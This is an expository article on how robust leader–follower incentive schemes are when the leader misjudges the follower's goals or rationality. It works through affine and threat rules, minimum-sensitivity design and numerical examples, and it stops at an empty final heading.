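# Robustness of incentive schemes when the follower's goals or rationality are misjudged

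## What an incentive strategy is and what it assumes about the follower

Incentive design is the study of how one party, the leader, can get another, the follower, to act as she wishes by announcing in advance how she will respond to what he does. The leader commits first, and the follower sees her commitment before he acts. For example, a road authority publishes a toll that rises with traffic, and drivers then choose their routes. *Stackelberg Strategies and Incentives in Multiperson Deterministic Decision Problems* (Zheng, Başar and Cruz, 1984) lists other cases: a government that uses subsidies and penalties to make chemical plants cooperate on water pollution, a utility company that influences consumption through its prices, and a headquarters that cannot dictate every task of a division and announces a profit-sharing policy instead.

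To choose an announcement, the leader has to predict what the follower will do under it. She bases this prediction on a nominal model, which describes what the follower wants, what he sees, and how the system responds to his actions. Any difference between this model and the actual follower or system is a misspecification, and it may cause a rule that works perfectly on the nominal model to work badly on the actual follower.

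### Committing to a rule

The theory grew out of the Stackelberg game, which the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced in 1934 for markets where one of two firms can move first. The leader in that game commits to an action, whereas in incentive design she commits to a rule that assigns one of her actions to every action the follower might take. Control theorists call such a rule an incentive strategy, and they often call the game a reverse Stackelberg game because the leader announces first but acts second. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, stress that announcing first makes her the leader. They add that she might want to wait for the follower's move because it may affect her payoff directly, and because it may reveal something he knows about the world and she does not.

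An example from Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, shows how much a leader can gain by announcing a rule instead of a fixed action. Write u for the leader's action and v for the follower's. Her cost is (v − 5)² + u², and his is u² + v² − uv. She would like v = 5 and u = 0, which would bring her cost to zero. If she commits to u = 0, he picks v = 0 and her cost is 25. Her best fixed action is u = 2, to which he answers v = 1, and her cost is 20. If she instead announces the rule u = 2v − 10, his cost becomes 3v² − 30v + 100, which is smallest at v = 5. The rule then gives u = 0, so her cost is zero. His cost is 25 under the rule, compared with 3 under her best fixed action.

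### The two-step method

Finding the best rule directly is hard because the leader has to search over functions, and the follower's best response (the action that is optimal by his own objective, given her rule) depends on the whole function. Ho and colleagues recall that researchers long thought such problems difficult even in the simplest dynamic setting, with linear dynamics and quadratic payoffs. An indirect method made them tractable. Zheng and Başar (1982) set it out in two steps in *Existence and derivation of optimal affine incentive schemes for Stackelberg games*.

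First, the leader works out the best result she could possibly attain. If she can observe the follower's action perfectly, she just pretends that she controls both actions and minimises her own cost. The answer is the desired pair: the action she wants from him and the action she wants to end up taking herself. Second, she looks for a rule that passes through the desired pair and makes his part of it his best response. In this second step her own cost function no longer matters. Everything depends on his, which is why an error about the follower does its damage here. (If she observes only part of what he does, the error gets into the first step as well, since she must then use his cost function to work out which pairs she can bring about at all.)

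Many rules can pass through the desired pair. The crudest is a threat strategy, which imposes a large penalty for even a small deviation. Zheng and colleagues show that when the follower's cost is continuous and strictly convex in the two actions together, a rule of this kind can induce any pair the leader wants. But Ho and colleagues point out that a severe penalty may also hurt the leader, which gives the follower reason to doubt that the leader would impose it.

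The alternative that control theorists prefer is an affine incentive strategy. It adds to the leader's desired action a slope times the follower's deviation from his desired action:

u = u* + s(v − v*),

where (u*, v*) is the desired pair and s is the slope. Small deviations now have small consequences. For Zheng and Başar the appeal of these rules is that they are simple to compute and carry out and contain no explicit threat. Sanjari, Bose and Başar (2023), in *Signaling-based Robust Incentive Designs with Randomized Monitoring*, likewise prefer "soft" smooth rules to threats, under which the leader's reaction can be large after a tiny deviation.

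The leader can find the slope of the rule from the follower's indifference curve through the desired pair. This curve contains all the combinations of u and v that the follower finds exactly as good as that pair. The announced rule is a line, and he may pick any point on it. If the line is tangent to the curve at the desired pair, and the set of combinations he likes at least as well is strictly convex, then the line touches that set only at the desired pair, and every other point on the line is worse for him. So the slope of the rule must equal the slope of his indifference curve at the desired pair, and a suitable slope exists as long as his cost responds there to changes in the leader's action.

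### A payment example

Suppose the follower chooses an amount of work v and receives a payment u, which may be negative, in which case he pays the leader. His cost is

(v − a)² − u.

The number a is the amount of work he would do if nobody paid him, and he becomes progressively worse off as he moves away from it in either direction. The leader believes a = 0. She wants v = 1 and would like to pay nothing for it, so her desired pair is v = 1, u = 0.

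She considers affine rules of the form u = s(v − 1), all of which pay nothing at v = 1. Under such a rule the follower's cost is (v − a)² − s(v − 1). To find his best response, set the derivative with respect to v equal to zero:

2(v − a) − s = 0, so v = a + s/2.

The second derivative is 2, which is positive, so this is indeed his minimum. For v to equal 1, the slope must be s = 2(1 − a). The leader puts in a = 0, gets s = 2, and announces

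u = 2(v − 1).

If she is right about a, he picks v = 1 and receives nothing. At that point, his marginal cost of work and his marginal pay are both 2, so he has no reason to raise or lower v.

The slope is the only part of the rule that depends on the leader's knowledge of the follower, and she computed it from the assumed a. If she had believed that a = 0.5, she would have announced a slope of 1. If the actual a is not zero, the rule with slope 2 leads him to choose a + 1 instead of 1, and her loss grows with the size of her error.

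For comparison, a threat strategy here could be no payment if v is exactly 1 and a fine of 10 otherwise. A follower with a = 0 complies, because complying costs him 1 and anything else costs at least 10. So does every follower whose a lies between about −2.2 and 4.2, since his cost of complying, (1 − a)², is then below 10. The threat strategy therefore works even if the leader is very wrong about what the follower wants, but it is not robust to small errors in the follower's execution. A follower who aims at 1 and lands on 0.99 pays the full 10, whereas under the affine rule he would have paid 0.02. Which rule is more robust depends on which of these errors the leader expects.

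The follower's cost is 1 under the affine rule, but it would be 0 if he did no work and received no pay, so the scheme works only if he cannot leave. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies such arrangements between a principal and an agent, adds a participation constraint, which requires that the follower do at least as well inside the scheme as by leaving it. Groot and colleagues note that this constraint does not appear directly in the control-theoretic formulations. In the example, the leader could satisfy it by adding 1 to every payment. This would not change the follower's choice of v, but it would change the desired pair, because she would now pay 1 for the work.

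### What the leader must know

The derivation used more than the number a. First, the leader needs to know the follower's objective, or at least the part of it that fixes the slope of his indifference curve at the desired pair. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) uses a quadratic game that shows how closely the rule depends on this objective. The follower has a private type ζ, a number that enters both players' costs. When the remaining parameter β is 2, the desired pair is u = v = ζ/4, and the affine rule u = −v/2 + 3ζ/8 induces it. The slope of this rule does not depend on ζ, but the constant term does, so a leader who does not know ζ cannot announce the rule and can at best substitute an estimate for ζ.

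She also needs to know what the follower knows. When some state of the world is uncertain, he minimises his expected cost given what he has observed, and the right slope may vary with that observation. In *Affine Incentive Schemes for Stochastic Systems with Dynamic Information*, Başar (1984) extends the affine construction to this case by assuming that the leader sees the follower's action and everything he observes. Sanjari and colleagues note that the standard assumptions in this literature give the leader access to the follower's observations, actions and objective function. If any of these assumptions fails, she may do worse.

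When the game runs over several periods, the follower's action today changes tomorrow's state and with it his later costs, so the leader must know how the system evolves and how far ahead the follower looks. *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* (2026) assumes a myopic follower, who minimises only his current cost net of the payment. A farsighted follower would solve a dynamic programming problem instead, and the leader would have to design her payments around its solution. Ratliff, Dong and colleagues (2019) observe in their review, *A Perspective on Incentive Design*, that control-theoretic approaches generally assume dynamics that are known or known up to some parameters, known probability distributions for outside disturbances, and reliable information that other parties cannot manipulate.

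Finally, the follower has to optimise. Zheng and Başar assume that he responds rationally, meaning that he minimises his cost. They also assume that the leader can observe his action and has the power to announce and enforce a rule.

Concern about these assumptions is about as old as the theory, and recent work has begun to drop some of them, especially the first. For example, *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) studies games in which the leader does not know the followers' utilities.

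### How the model can be wrong

Cruz and Başar (1985), in *Stochastic Dynamic Systems with Multiple Decision Makers and Parametric Uncertainties*, a report to the United States Air Force on their first year of work, sorted unknown parameters by where they enter the problem. They may enter through the objective functions, when one decision maker does not fully know what another is minimising. In the payment example, that is an error about a. They may enter through the system response, as when the follower's work v produces an output of bv and the leader has misjudged b. Or they may enter through the measurements. If the leader's meter reads ten per cent too high and the follower knows it, she pays 2(1.1v − 1) and he works 1.1 units instead of 1, although she was right about his objective.

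The report describes three ways to handle unknown parameters. In the first, minimum sensitivity, the leader assumes nominal values for the parameters and, among the rules that work at those values, picks one whose performance degrades least when the parameters change slightly. This requires more than one workable rule, which the leader often has. Başar's 1984 paper contains an example with two optimal affine rules. Even where the slope is unique, as in the payment example, the leader can add a curved term to flatten the follower's response to the unknown parameter. In the second, learning, she starts with statistical beliefs about the parameters and updates them as observations come in. In the third, minimax, she knows only that the parameters lie in certain sets, and she designs for the worst values in them.

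Cruz and Başar thought minimax suited mainly to teams, whose members share one objective. With several objectives they called it "somewhat ambiguous", because a design that guards against the worst case for one objective may not do so for another. In the payment example, suppose a can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 and the rule stays u = 2(v − 1). The follower fares worst at a = −0.5, where his cost is 2. The leader pays the most at a = 0.5, where the follower works 1.5 units and receives 1, so no single a is the worst case for both. Cruz and Başar allowed that the approach could still apply if different unknown parameters affect the different objectives. One can also avoid the problem by counting only the leader's cost, which is reasonable if the follower knows his own a and simply responds.

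All three of the report's categories concern parameters that somebody does not know. They don't cover a follower who fails to optimise because he miscalculates, acts out of habit, or stops searching once an action seems good enough. This needs its own category, usually called bounded rationality, because a corrected objective that fits his behaviour under one rule can mispredict it under the next. Suppose the follower in the payment example has a = 0 but always stops ten per cent short of his best action. Under the rule with slope 2 he picks 0.9, as would an optimiser with a = −0.1. If the leader raises the slope to 4, that optimiser moves to 1.9, while the actual follower moves to 1.8. And if the follower's errors vary from day to day, no fixed value of a fits them.

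There are good reasons to expect such followers. Ratliff and colleagues point out that users of a service may not know their own utility precisely and may still be learning what they value. A follower may also have little reason to be careful, because under the affine rule, picking 0.9 instead of 1 raises his cost only from 1 to 1.01. The control literature has given this some attention. Zheng and colleagues mention threats that punish a deviation for only two or three stages instead of forever, and Güçlü and colleagues allow a follower whose total expected cost exceeds his minimum by up to a stated amount. Still, some thirty years after the first affine rules, Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn's (2012) survey, *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part II*, listed robustness to a follower's unintentional deviations among the open problems. They knew of only one approach, which punishes such deviations,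 and said it was unclear how much the punishment costs the leader.

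## How the leader's loss grows when she misjudges the follower's objective

Suppose the follower optimises without mistakes and the leader is wrong only about what he wants. Her rule then leads him to an action other than the one she planned for. Her loss depends on how far the error shifts his action and how her payoff changes with that shift. A small error may cause almost no loss or wipe out everything she hoped to gain from the scheme, and she cannot tell which from the size of the error alone.

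### How far the follower moves

Let c(u, v; a) be the follower's cost, where a is the parameter that the leader may have wrong, and let u = γ(v) be her rule. Once she has announced the rule, his cost depends only on his own action. Call this total cost F(v; a) = c(γ(v), v; a), and let subscripts stand for derivatives. At his best response his marginal cost is zero:

F_v(v; a) = 0.

If a changes by a small amount da, his marginal cost at the old action changes by F_va da. He then moves by some amount dv, which changes his marginal cost by F_vv dv, until it is back at zero. So F_va da + F_vv dv = 0, and

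dv/da = −F_va / F_vv.

The follower's shift equals minus the effect of the parameter on his marginal cost, divided by the curvature of his total cost under the rule. The minus sign is there because he moves in the direction that lowers his cost. The curvature measures how quickly his marginal cost changes as he moves away from his best action. If it is high, a small move brings his marginal cost back to zero.

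In the payment example, the leader assumes a = 0 and announces u = 2(v − 1), so the follower's total cost is (v − a)² − 2(v − 1). Since F_va = −2 and F_vv = 2, his choice of v shifts by one unit for every unit of the leader's error about a. This agrees with the exact answer, v = 1 + a.

The leader's rule can add to the curvature of the follower's cost. In the example from Groot and colleagues, the follower's cost is u² + v² − uv and the leader announces u = 2v − 10 to bring him to v = 5. Suppose his cost is actually u² + (v − a)² − uv, but she assumes a = 0. With a fixed u, he would again move one unit for every unit of a. Under her rule, his total cost becomes 3v² − (30 + 2a)v + 100 + a². Its curvature is 6 instead of 2, so he picks v = 5 + a/3, moving only a third of a unit for every unit of a.

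The leader can carry out the two-step method without knowing this curvature, because the slope in Başar's construction depends only on the two derivatives of the follower's cost at the desired pair, one for each player's action. Two followers with the same derivatives there get the same rule, and if the leader is right about them, both do exactly what she wants. But suppose that their total costs under the rule have curvatures of 2 and 0.2, and that she has misjudged the marginal cost of each by 0.1. The first follower then misses the action she wants by 0.05, and the second by about 0.5. To know how much an error would hurt her, the leader therefore also needs to know the curvature.

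The formula holds only for small errors. Suppose the leader is right that a = 0 but misjudges how strongly the follower dislikes leaving his preferred amount of work. His cost is k(v − a)² − u, and she assumes k = 1 when it is actually 0.8. The formula predicts that he moves from 1 to 1.2, but his exact response is 1/k, or 1.25.

A threat strategy can be seen as an extreme case, since the follower's total cost has a sharp minimum at the desired action instead of a smooth one. Small changes in a do not change his action, but once a exceeds about 4.2, the fine of 10 no longer deters him and his action jumps from 1 to a.

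### When the loss is quadratic

Let L(u, v) be the leader's cost. As the follower moves, her rule moves her own action too, so what matters is her cost along the rule, ℓ(v) = L(γ(v), v). If he ends up at v* + Δ instead of v*, her loss is approximately

ℓ′(v*)Δ + ½ℓ″(v*)Δ².

When the desired pair is an interior minimum of L, a small change in either action has no first-order effect on the leader's cost. So ℓ′(v*) is zero whatever the slope of the rule, and only the squared term remains. For small errors, Δ is proportional to the error, so the loss grows with the square of the error.

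The payment example works this way if payments add nothing to the leader's cost, for instance because they are privileges she has in abundance. Her cost is then (v − 1)², and with v = 1 + a her loss is a². An error of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01, and an error of 0.01 gives a loss of 0.0001. In the example from Groot and colleagues, her cost is (v − 5)² + u². The follower picks v = 5 + a/3, the rule then gives u = 2a/3, and her loss is 5a²/9. Most of this loss comes from the change in her own action, which is twice the change in his because the rule has a slope of 2.

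Sanjari and colleagues give a numerical example in which the leader designs for a parameter value of 2 and the actual value is 1.5. Under one affine rule that would have been optimal at 2, they estimate by simulation that her cost is 0.164, compared with 0.139 if she had been right. An error of a quarter of the assumed value raises her cost by about 18 per cent. Because both players' costs are quadratic, half the error should raise her cost by about a quarter as much, or roughly 0.006. Sanjari and colleagues also construct a rule under which the full error does not raise her cost.

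When the leader's desired pair is the best possible outcome for her, a rough estimate of the follower is good enough, and improving a good estimate gains her little.

### When the loss is linear

Payments usually cost money. Suppose each unit the leader pays costs her one unit, so that her cost is (v − 1)² + u. The follower works 1 + a units and receives 2a. Her loss is therefore

a² + 2a.

For small errors, the second term dominates. Her loss is now 0.21 instead of 0.01 for an error of 0.1, and 0.0201 instead of 0.0001 for an error of 0.01. Making the error ten times smaller now makes the loss only about ten times smaller, instead of a hundred times smaller.

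This happens because the desired pair no longer minimises her cost. At v = 1 and u = 0 she would still like to pay less, and only her own decision or something outside the model stops her. Any change in what she pays therefore affects her cost at first order, and the change can be in her favour. If a = −0.1, the follower works 0.9 units and pays her 0.2, so her "loss" is −0.19. She is better off than if she had known the true a, announced a slope of 2.2 and got exactly the pair she planned.

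If positive and negative errors are equally likely, the linear parts cancel on average. For example, if a is 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, her expected loss is 0.01, the same as when payments cost her nothing. So the linear term matters most to a leader who has only one follower, and so cannot average over many, or whose errors are mostly in one direction. A leader who regularly underestimates how much people would work unpaid, for instance, will overpay all of them.

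The leader's first-order loss from the follower's deviation also depends on how far their interests conflict. In *Solving Strongly Convex and Smooth Stackelberg Games Without Modeling the Follower* (2023), the leader commits to an action rather than a rule, and her sensitivity to the follower depends on the derivative of her cost with respect to his action, taken at his best response. If both have the same cost function, this derivative is zero, because his best response minimises that function over his action. A small deviation by him then raises her cost only at second order, as in the quadratic case, even if her own action is far from ideal. If their interests differ, the derivative is generally not zero.

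### When the loss jumps

Both calculations assume that the follower's action changes smoothly as the leader's error grows. He may instead switch to a completely different action, and if the leader's design left him exactly indifferent between the two, an arbitrarily small error is enough to make him switch.

Suppose that he can leave the scheme. Leaving costs him nothing and gives the leader no work. To meet his participation constraint, she adds a base payment of 1 and announces u = 1 + 2(v − 1). If he stays, he works 1 + a units and receives 1 + 2a, and his cost is

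1 − (1 + 2a) = −2a.

At a = 0, staying and leaving are equally good for the follower, so the base payment is the smallest that keeps him. He gains by staying if a is positive, but leaves if a is even slightly negative. At a = −0.01, he leaves even though staying would make him only 0.02 worse off, and if payments are free to the leader, her loss jumps from 0 to 1.

The table compares the leader's loss in the three versions of the example. In the first two, the follower cannot leave and the rule is u = 2(v − 1). In the third, he can leave, the base payment is 1, and payments cost the leader nothing.

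| True a | Loss if payments are free | Loss if payments cost her money | Loss if he can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.04 | −0.36 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

When the follower can leave, negative errors cause the leader's largest losses, although they saved her money when he had to stay. Her loss jumps when he leaves, by an amount that depends on what the work is worth to her. If payments cost her money, his leaving also saves her the base payment of 1, which in this example happens to equal the value of the lost work. If her cost were 10(v − 1)² + u, she would lose 10 and save 1, for a net loss of 9.

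Optimisation tends to make the follower exactly indifferent. As long as he strictly prefers to stay, a leader who counts her payments as a cost can pay him a little less and still keep him, so she lowers the payment until he is indifferent. The same happens when a seller charges exactly what she believes a buyer will pay. The better the design is on the nominal model, the closer the follower tends to be to indifference.

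The usual solution concept, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) explains that her result may become much worse if he responds even slightly suboptimally. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) accepts the assumption as reasonable for a single follower, who loses nothing by breaking ties in her favour. The assumption is harder to defend with several followers, because they may have several equilibria among themselves, and the one the leader likes best may be worse for all of them than some other outcome. The paper's leader therefore plans for the equilibrium that is worst for her.

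She can also leave a margin for error by raising the base payment. In the example, a base payment of 1.2 keeps every follower whose a is at least −0.1, but it costs her an extra 0.2 for every follower who would have stayed anyway.

### Whether the loss vanishes as the model improves

As a leader gathers data, her models of the follower get closer to the truth. In the smooth versions of the payment example, her loss then goes to zero. If she estimates a as â, she announces a slope of 2(1 − â), and the follower picks 1 + a − â, which approaches 1 as the estimate improves.

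Sanjari and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind (Theorem 3). The leader may be wrong about the follower's cost function and about the joint distribution of the uncertain state and the two players' private observations. She sees the follower's action and observation only some of the time, but she sees both with positive probability. For each model in a sequence that converges to the true one, she computes an affine rule that is within ε of optimal for that model. The actual follower then responds according to his true cost and the true distribution. In the limit, her performance comes within ε of what the right rule for the true model would achieve.

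The models must converge in a fairly strong sense. The assumed cost functions must approach the true one uniformly, so that the largest gap over all pairs of actions goes to zero. The assumed distributions must converge in total variation, so that the largest error in the probability of any event also goes to zero. The follower's costs must be strictly convex and continuously differentiable, a single constant must bound both players' costs, and the follower's actions must come from a compact (closed and bounded) set. The leader's action must also affect the follower's expected cost at the planned actions, since otherwise she cannot use it to influence him.

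Some of these conditions exclude common cases. Sanjari and colleagues call convergence in total variation demanding when the leader learns from data. If she estimates the distribution of a continuous quantity by the frequencies in her sample, her estimate puts all its probability on finitely many values, which together have probability zero under the true distribution. The two distributions then stay as far apart as possible in total variation, however large the sample. She needs some structure to avoid this. For instance, convergence holds if each observation is a known function of the state plus independent noise, and her estimates of the noise densities converge. The bound on costs is restrictive too, since it rules out quadratic costs with a normally distributed state, which is the setting of the paper's own numerical examples.

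The theorem also assumes that, as the models converge, the response the leader predicts and the response the follower actually gives each have a single limit point. Without this, his actual response could keep switching between two patterns while her model improves. Sanjari and colleagues have not verified the assumption and leave the question of when it holds to future research. This gap is substantial, because whether the actual response settles down is much of what a leader would want to know. The theorem gives no rate of convergence either, so she cannot use it to decide how much data is enough.

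Strict convexity and an affine rule together give the follower a single best response, so he is never indifferent between two distant actions. He also has no option to leave in the model. If either protection is missing, the leader's loss may persist however accurate her estimate becomes. Suppose the follower in the payment example can leave, the true a is 0, and the leader's successive estimates are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Each time, she adjusts the slope and the base payment so that the follower she has in mind is just willing to stay. For an estimate â, staying would leave the actual follower worse off by 2â(1 − â), which is 0.18, then about 0.02, then about 0.002. He therefore leaves every time, and the leader gets no work from him even when her error has almost disappeared.

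*Optimization frameworks and sensitivity analysis of Stackelberg mean-field games* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2022) finds the same behaviour in games with one leader and infinitely many identical followers. The leader's shortfall does not vanish as the perturbed model converges to the true one. A plausible reason is that the true model may have equilibria that no nearby model has, and a leader who checks only her own model's equilibria overlooks them. Guo and colleagues conclude that to get close to the optimum, she has to be more pessimistic and solve a relaxed version of the game that allows for model errors. In the payment example, this corresponds to setting the base payment slightly above the minimum her estimate seems to require.

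### When a wrong model lowers the leader's cost

In the example with costly payments, the leader gained by overestimating *a*. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) shows that something similar can happen, for a different reason, in games that run over several periods. The leader in these games announces either a fixed sequence of controls (open loop) or a set of gains that turn the current state of the system into her next control (feedback), rather than a response to the follower's action. The system is linear, and the horizon is finite.

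The leader starts with one belief about how the follower responds. Later she receives an updated belief, solves the rest of the game again and announces a new plan. The follower always gives his true best response to the current plan. Holding the correct belief from beginning to end is not always best for the leader.

With open-loop plans, the cause is time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is optimal at the start may stop being optimal halfway through. For example, a government may promise low taxes to attract factories, then prefer to raise them once the factories are built. When the leader solves the game again at the update, she abandons the second half of her original plan even if her model was right all along. But the first half made sense only if the second half followed. A wrong model may happen to give her a first half that better suits what she does after the update. Salinas-Rodriguez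 and colleagues prove that the correct belief is best for the rest of the game if both beliefs lead the system to the same state by the time of the update, but they note that this condition is restrictive and generally fails.

Feedback plans are time-consistent, so solving again in a later period gives the same plan. But the usual solution chooses the gain for each period while holding the later gains fixed, and the resulting sequence need not be the best of all sequences. When a better sequence exists, some wrong belief about the follower leads the leader to one. In one eight-period example, the follower puts a weight of 4 on keeping the state near zero and 24 on saving effort, but the leader believes the weights are 29 and 12. The objective she minimizes is 299.4 with the wrong belief and 347.2 with the correct one. This is probably because she expects the follower to work hard and plans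 to do little herself, which leaves the actual follower to do more. In an open-loop example, her objective is 1390.6 with wrong beliefs and 1493.9 with the correct one.

Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues used simulations to test how often a leader does best with wrong beliefs about the follower's objective. The leader tries to follow a path while avoiding the follower, who may track her, avoid her or ignore her. They ran 1,000 games of 20 periods for each experiment, with random starting positions and paths. Wrong beliefs "occasionally" gave the leader the lowest cost when the follower tracked or avoided her, but never when he ignored her. With open-loop plans, this happened more often the more frequently she replanned, while the frequency of replanning made no difference with feedback plans.

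A leader still has no reason to prefer a wrong model. She cannot tell which error would help her unless she knows the follower's true objective, and if she knew it and could commit, she could look for the better plan directly. The open-loop result also depends on the follower not foreseeing that she will revise the plans she announces. In the simulations, the leader's cost was on average closest to the lowest achievable when her belief was correct, while the average gap for wrong beliefs was "quite large". A leader who kept updating her belief from what she observed also came close to the lowest cost.

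## Designing the rule so that the follower's response hardly depends on the unknown parameter

A leader who cannot learn the follower's objective well enough can look for a rule that makes her errors about it matter less. When she misjudges a parameter a, his action shifts by the effect of a on his marginal cost, divided by the curvature of his total cost under her rule. The rule affects both quantities, so she can try to reduce the effect of a to zero or make the curvature large. Control theorists developed the first method in the early 1980s and called it minimum sensitivity. The second method punishes deviations more heavily, and threats are its extreme form.

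### Choosing among rules that work on the nominal model

Cansever and Başar (1982), in *A minimum sensitivity approach to incentive design problems*, introduced "robust" incentive schemes for a leader who does not know the exact values of some parameters in the follower's cost. She still wants to minimise her own cost, but adds a second criterion, a sensitivity function that measures how much the outcome changes when those parameters differ from their nominal values.

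The leader first works out her desired pair at the parameter's nominal value, then finds all the rules of some convenient form, such as affine rules, that induce it there. For each of these rules, she calculates the derivative of the follower's best response with respect to the parameter. She announces the rule that makes this derivative zero or, if none does, as close to zero as possible. If several rules make it zero, she can use the second derivative to choose among them, and so on.

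All these rules lead to the same pair at the nominal value, so the leader loses nothing by choosing the least sensitive one if her model is right. If her model is wrong and the first derivative of the follower's response is zero, his response shifts roughly in proportion to the square of her error rather than the error itself. If her loss grows with the square of that shift, it then grows with the fourth power of her error. This protection holds only for small errors, because the derivatives describe his response only near the nominal value.

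### Where the freedom comes from

The method needs more than one rule to choose from. In the payment example only one affine rule works, because the leader can choose only the slope, which must equal 2(1 − a) at the nominal a. Nonlinear terms give her more rules, but no smooth rule could make two followers with different values of a both pick v = 1. Each picks 1 only if his marginal pay there equals his own 2(1 − a), and a smooth rule has a single slope at that point.

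The leader has more rules to choose from if she controls several actions. *A Full Characterization of the Set of Optimal Affine Solutions* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) describes every affine rule that induces a desired pair. When the follower's cost is smooth and each player has one action, the only such rule is the line tangent to the follower's indifference curve at that pair. When the leader has two actions and the follower has one, the tangent is a plane, which contains infinitely many lines through the pair. The leader also has a choice if the indifference curve has a corner at the desired pair, because many lines can touch a corner without crossing the curve.

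Suppose that the leader in the payment example can also grant or withdraw hours on a piece of equipment, and that each hour is worth a to the follower, because people who would do more work unpaid also enjoy the equipment more. She pays 2(v − 1) in money and withdraws 2(v − 1) hours. His cost is then

(v − a)² − 2(v − 1) + 2a(v − 1),

which is smallest at v = 1 for every a. A follower with a higher a is keener to work, but he also loses more by working too much, and the two effects cancel.

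Groot and colleagues suggest choosing among the rules for a different reason. If a rule runs close to the follower's indifference curve, he loses almost nothing by straying far from the desired action, so they would replace it with one that leaves the curve more sharply. This guards against carelessness rather than a wrong parameter, and the two criteria may favour different rules. They also use the full set of rules to handle limits on the leader's actions. In one of their examples, the standard formula gives a rule that would require actions outside her limits, but other rules in the set stay within them.

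In Cansever and Başar's *Optimum/near-optimum incentive policies for stochastic decision problems involving parametric uncertainty* (1985), the leader's private information gives her freedom in choosing the rule. Neither player fully knows the state of nature, but the leader knows everything the follower knows and something more, so she can let the slope of her rule vary with what only she knows. The follower has to act without that knowledge, so he responds to an average over the possible slopes. Many patterns of slopes lead the nominal follower to the desired action, and the leader picks the one that makes his response least sensitive to the unknown parameter. The paper treats one-dimensional actions in detail and ends with an application to a firm with several divisions.

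### A quadratic example

Let the state z be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let only the leader see it. The follower's cost is

v² + (a − v − u − z)²,

so he wants to keep his own action small and the total v + u + z close to a. The leader assumes a = 3. Her loss is (v − 1)² + (u + z/2)², which makes her desired pair v = 1 and u = −z/2. She announces

u = −z/2 + Q(v − 1).

Under this rule the follower's cost is v² + (a − v − z/2 − Q(v − 1))², and he minimises its average over the two values of z. Setting the derivative to zero at v = 1 gives the condition for him to choose the desired action:

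1 = average of (1 + Q)(a − 1 − z/2).

If Q is the same in both states, this becomes 1 = 2(1 + Q) at a = 3, so Q = −1/2. The follower's response is then v = (2a − 1)/5, which changes by 0.4 per unit of a. The leader's loss is 1.25(v − 1)², or 0.2 times the square of her error in estimating a.

Now let her use a slope Q₁ when z = 1 and Q₂ when z = −1. At a = 3 the condition becomes

1.5(1 + Q₁) + 2.5(1 + Q₂) = 2.

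This is one equation for two slopes, so she can impose a second one. The parameter a drops out of the follower's condition if 1 + Q averages to zero:

(1 + Q₁) + (1 + Q₂) = 0.

The solution is Q₁ = −3 and Q₂ = 1. The follower then chooses v = 1 for every a, so the leader loses nothing however wrong she is about a. The protection covers large errors as well as small ones because the follower's cost is quadratic, which makes his response linear in a.

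It works because he would lower v by 0.4 for every unit of a if he knew that z = 1, and raise it by 0.4 if he knew that z = −1. Since he does not know z, he keeps v at 1.

Başar and Cansever (1985), in *Robust Incentive Policies for Stochastic Decision Problems*, solve a general class of these problems using what they call orthogonality relations. They obtain smooth rules that make the follower's response either minimally sensitive or totally insensitive to the parameters. In the example, the two values of 1 + Q form a vector, (−2, 2). The insensitivity condition requires this vector to be orthogonal to (1, 1). The nominal condition fixes its inner product with (1.5, 2.5), whose entries measure how strongly the follower's cost reacts to the leader's action in each state. If the leader's private information can take more values, the vector has more entries and she can set more derivatives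 to zero.

If the leader wanted u = −z instead of u = −z/2, her private information would not let her make the follower's response completely insensitive to her error. Her planned action would cancel the state exactly, so the follower's cost would be equally sensitive to her action in both states. The nominal condition would then require 1 + Q to average 1/2, while insensitivity would require it to average zero. She could still reduce his response by spreading the two slopes far apart, which raises the curvature of his cost. With 1 + Q equal to 3.5 in one state and −2.5 in the other, her loss falls from 0.2 to about 0.024 times the square of her error, but it never reaches zero however far apart the slopes are. Cansever's doctoral thesis, *Incentive Control Strategies for Decision Problems With Parametric Uncertainties* (1985), similarly contains policies whose performance comes arbitrarily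 close to what the leader could achieve without uncertainty.

### What the protection costs

The insensitive rule uses steep slopes, so the leader's own action swings when the follower deviates for any other reason. If he aims at 1 but accidentally lands on 1 + e, her expected loss is (1 + average of Q²)e², which is 1.25e² with the constant slope and 6e² with the slopes −3 and 1. If his accidents average zero and are unrelated to a, the insensitive rule is better for her only when her error about a is at least about five times the typical size of his accidents.

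The rule also depends on the follower not knowing z. If he learns z before acting, then at a = 3 he chooses 0.2 when z = 1 and 1.8 when z = −1. The leader's expected loss is then 3.84, even though she was right about a. With the constant slope, he would choose 0.8 or 1.2 and she would lose only 0.05. The insensitive rule gives him a much stronger reason to learn z, since knowing it lowers his expected cost by 3.2, from 5.25 to 2.05, compared with 0.05 under the constant slope.

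She can compromise with slopes of −2 and 0.4, which also satisfy the nominal condition. They remove nine tenths of the loss from misjudging a, and their accident cost is about half that of the fully insensitive rule.

| Slope when z = 1 | Slope when z = −1 | Loss if a is wrong by 1 | Loss if he deviates by 1 by accident | Expected loss if he learns z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
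| −2 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 3.08 | 4.32 |
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3.84 |

The last two columns assume the leader is right about a. The compromise does not help against a follower who learns z, and is then slightly worse than the fully insensitive rule. A leader who doubts she can keep her information secret should probably stay with the constant slope, unless her error about a may be large.

### Teams that disagree about their goal

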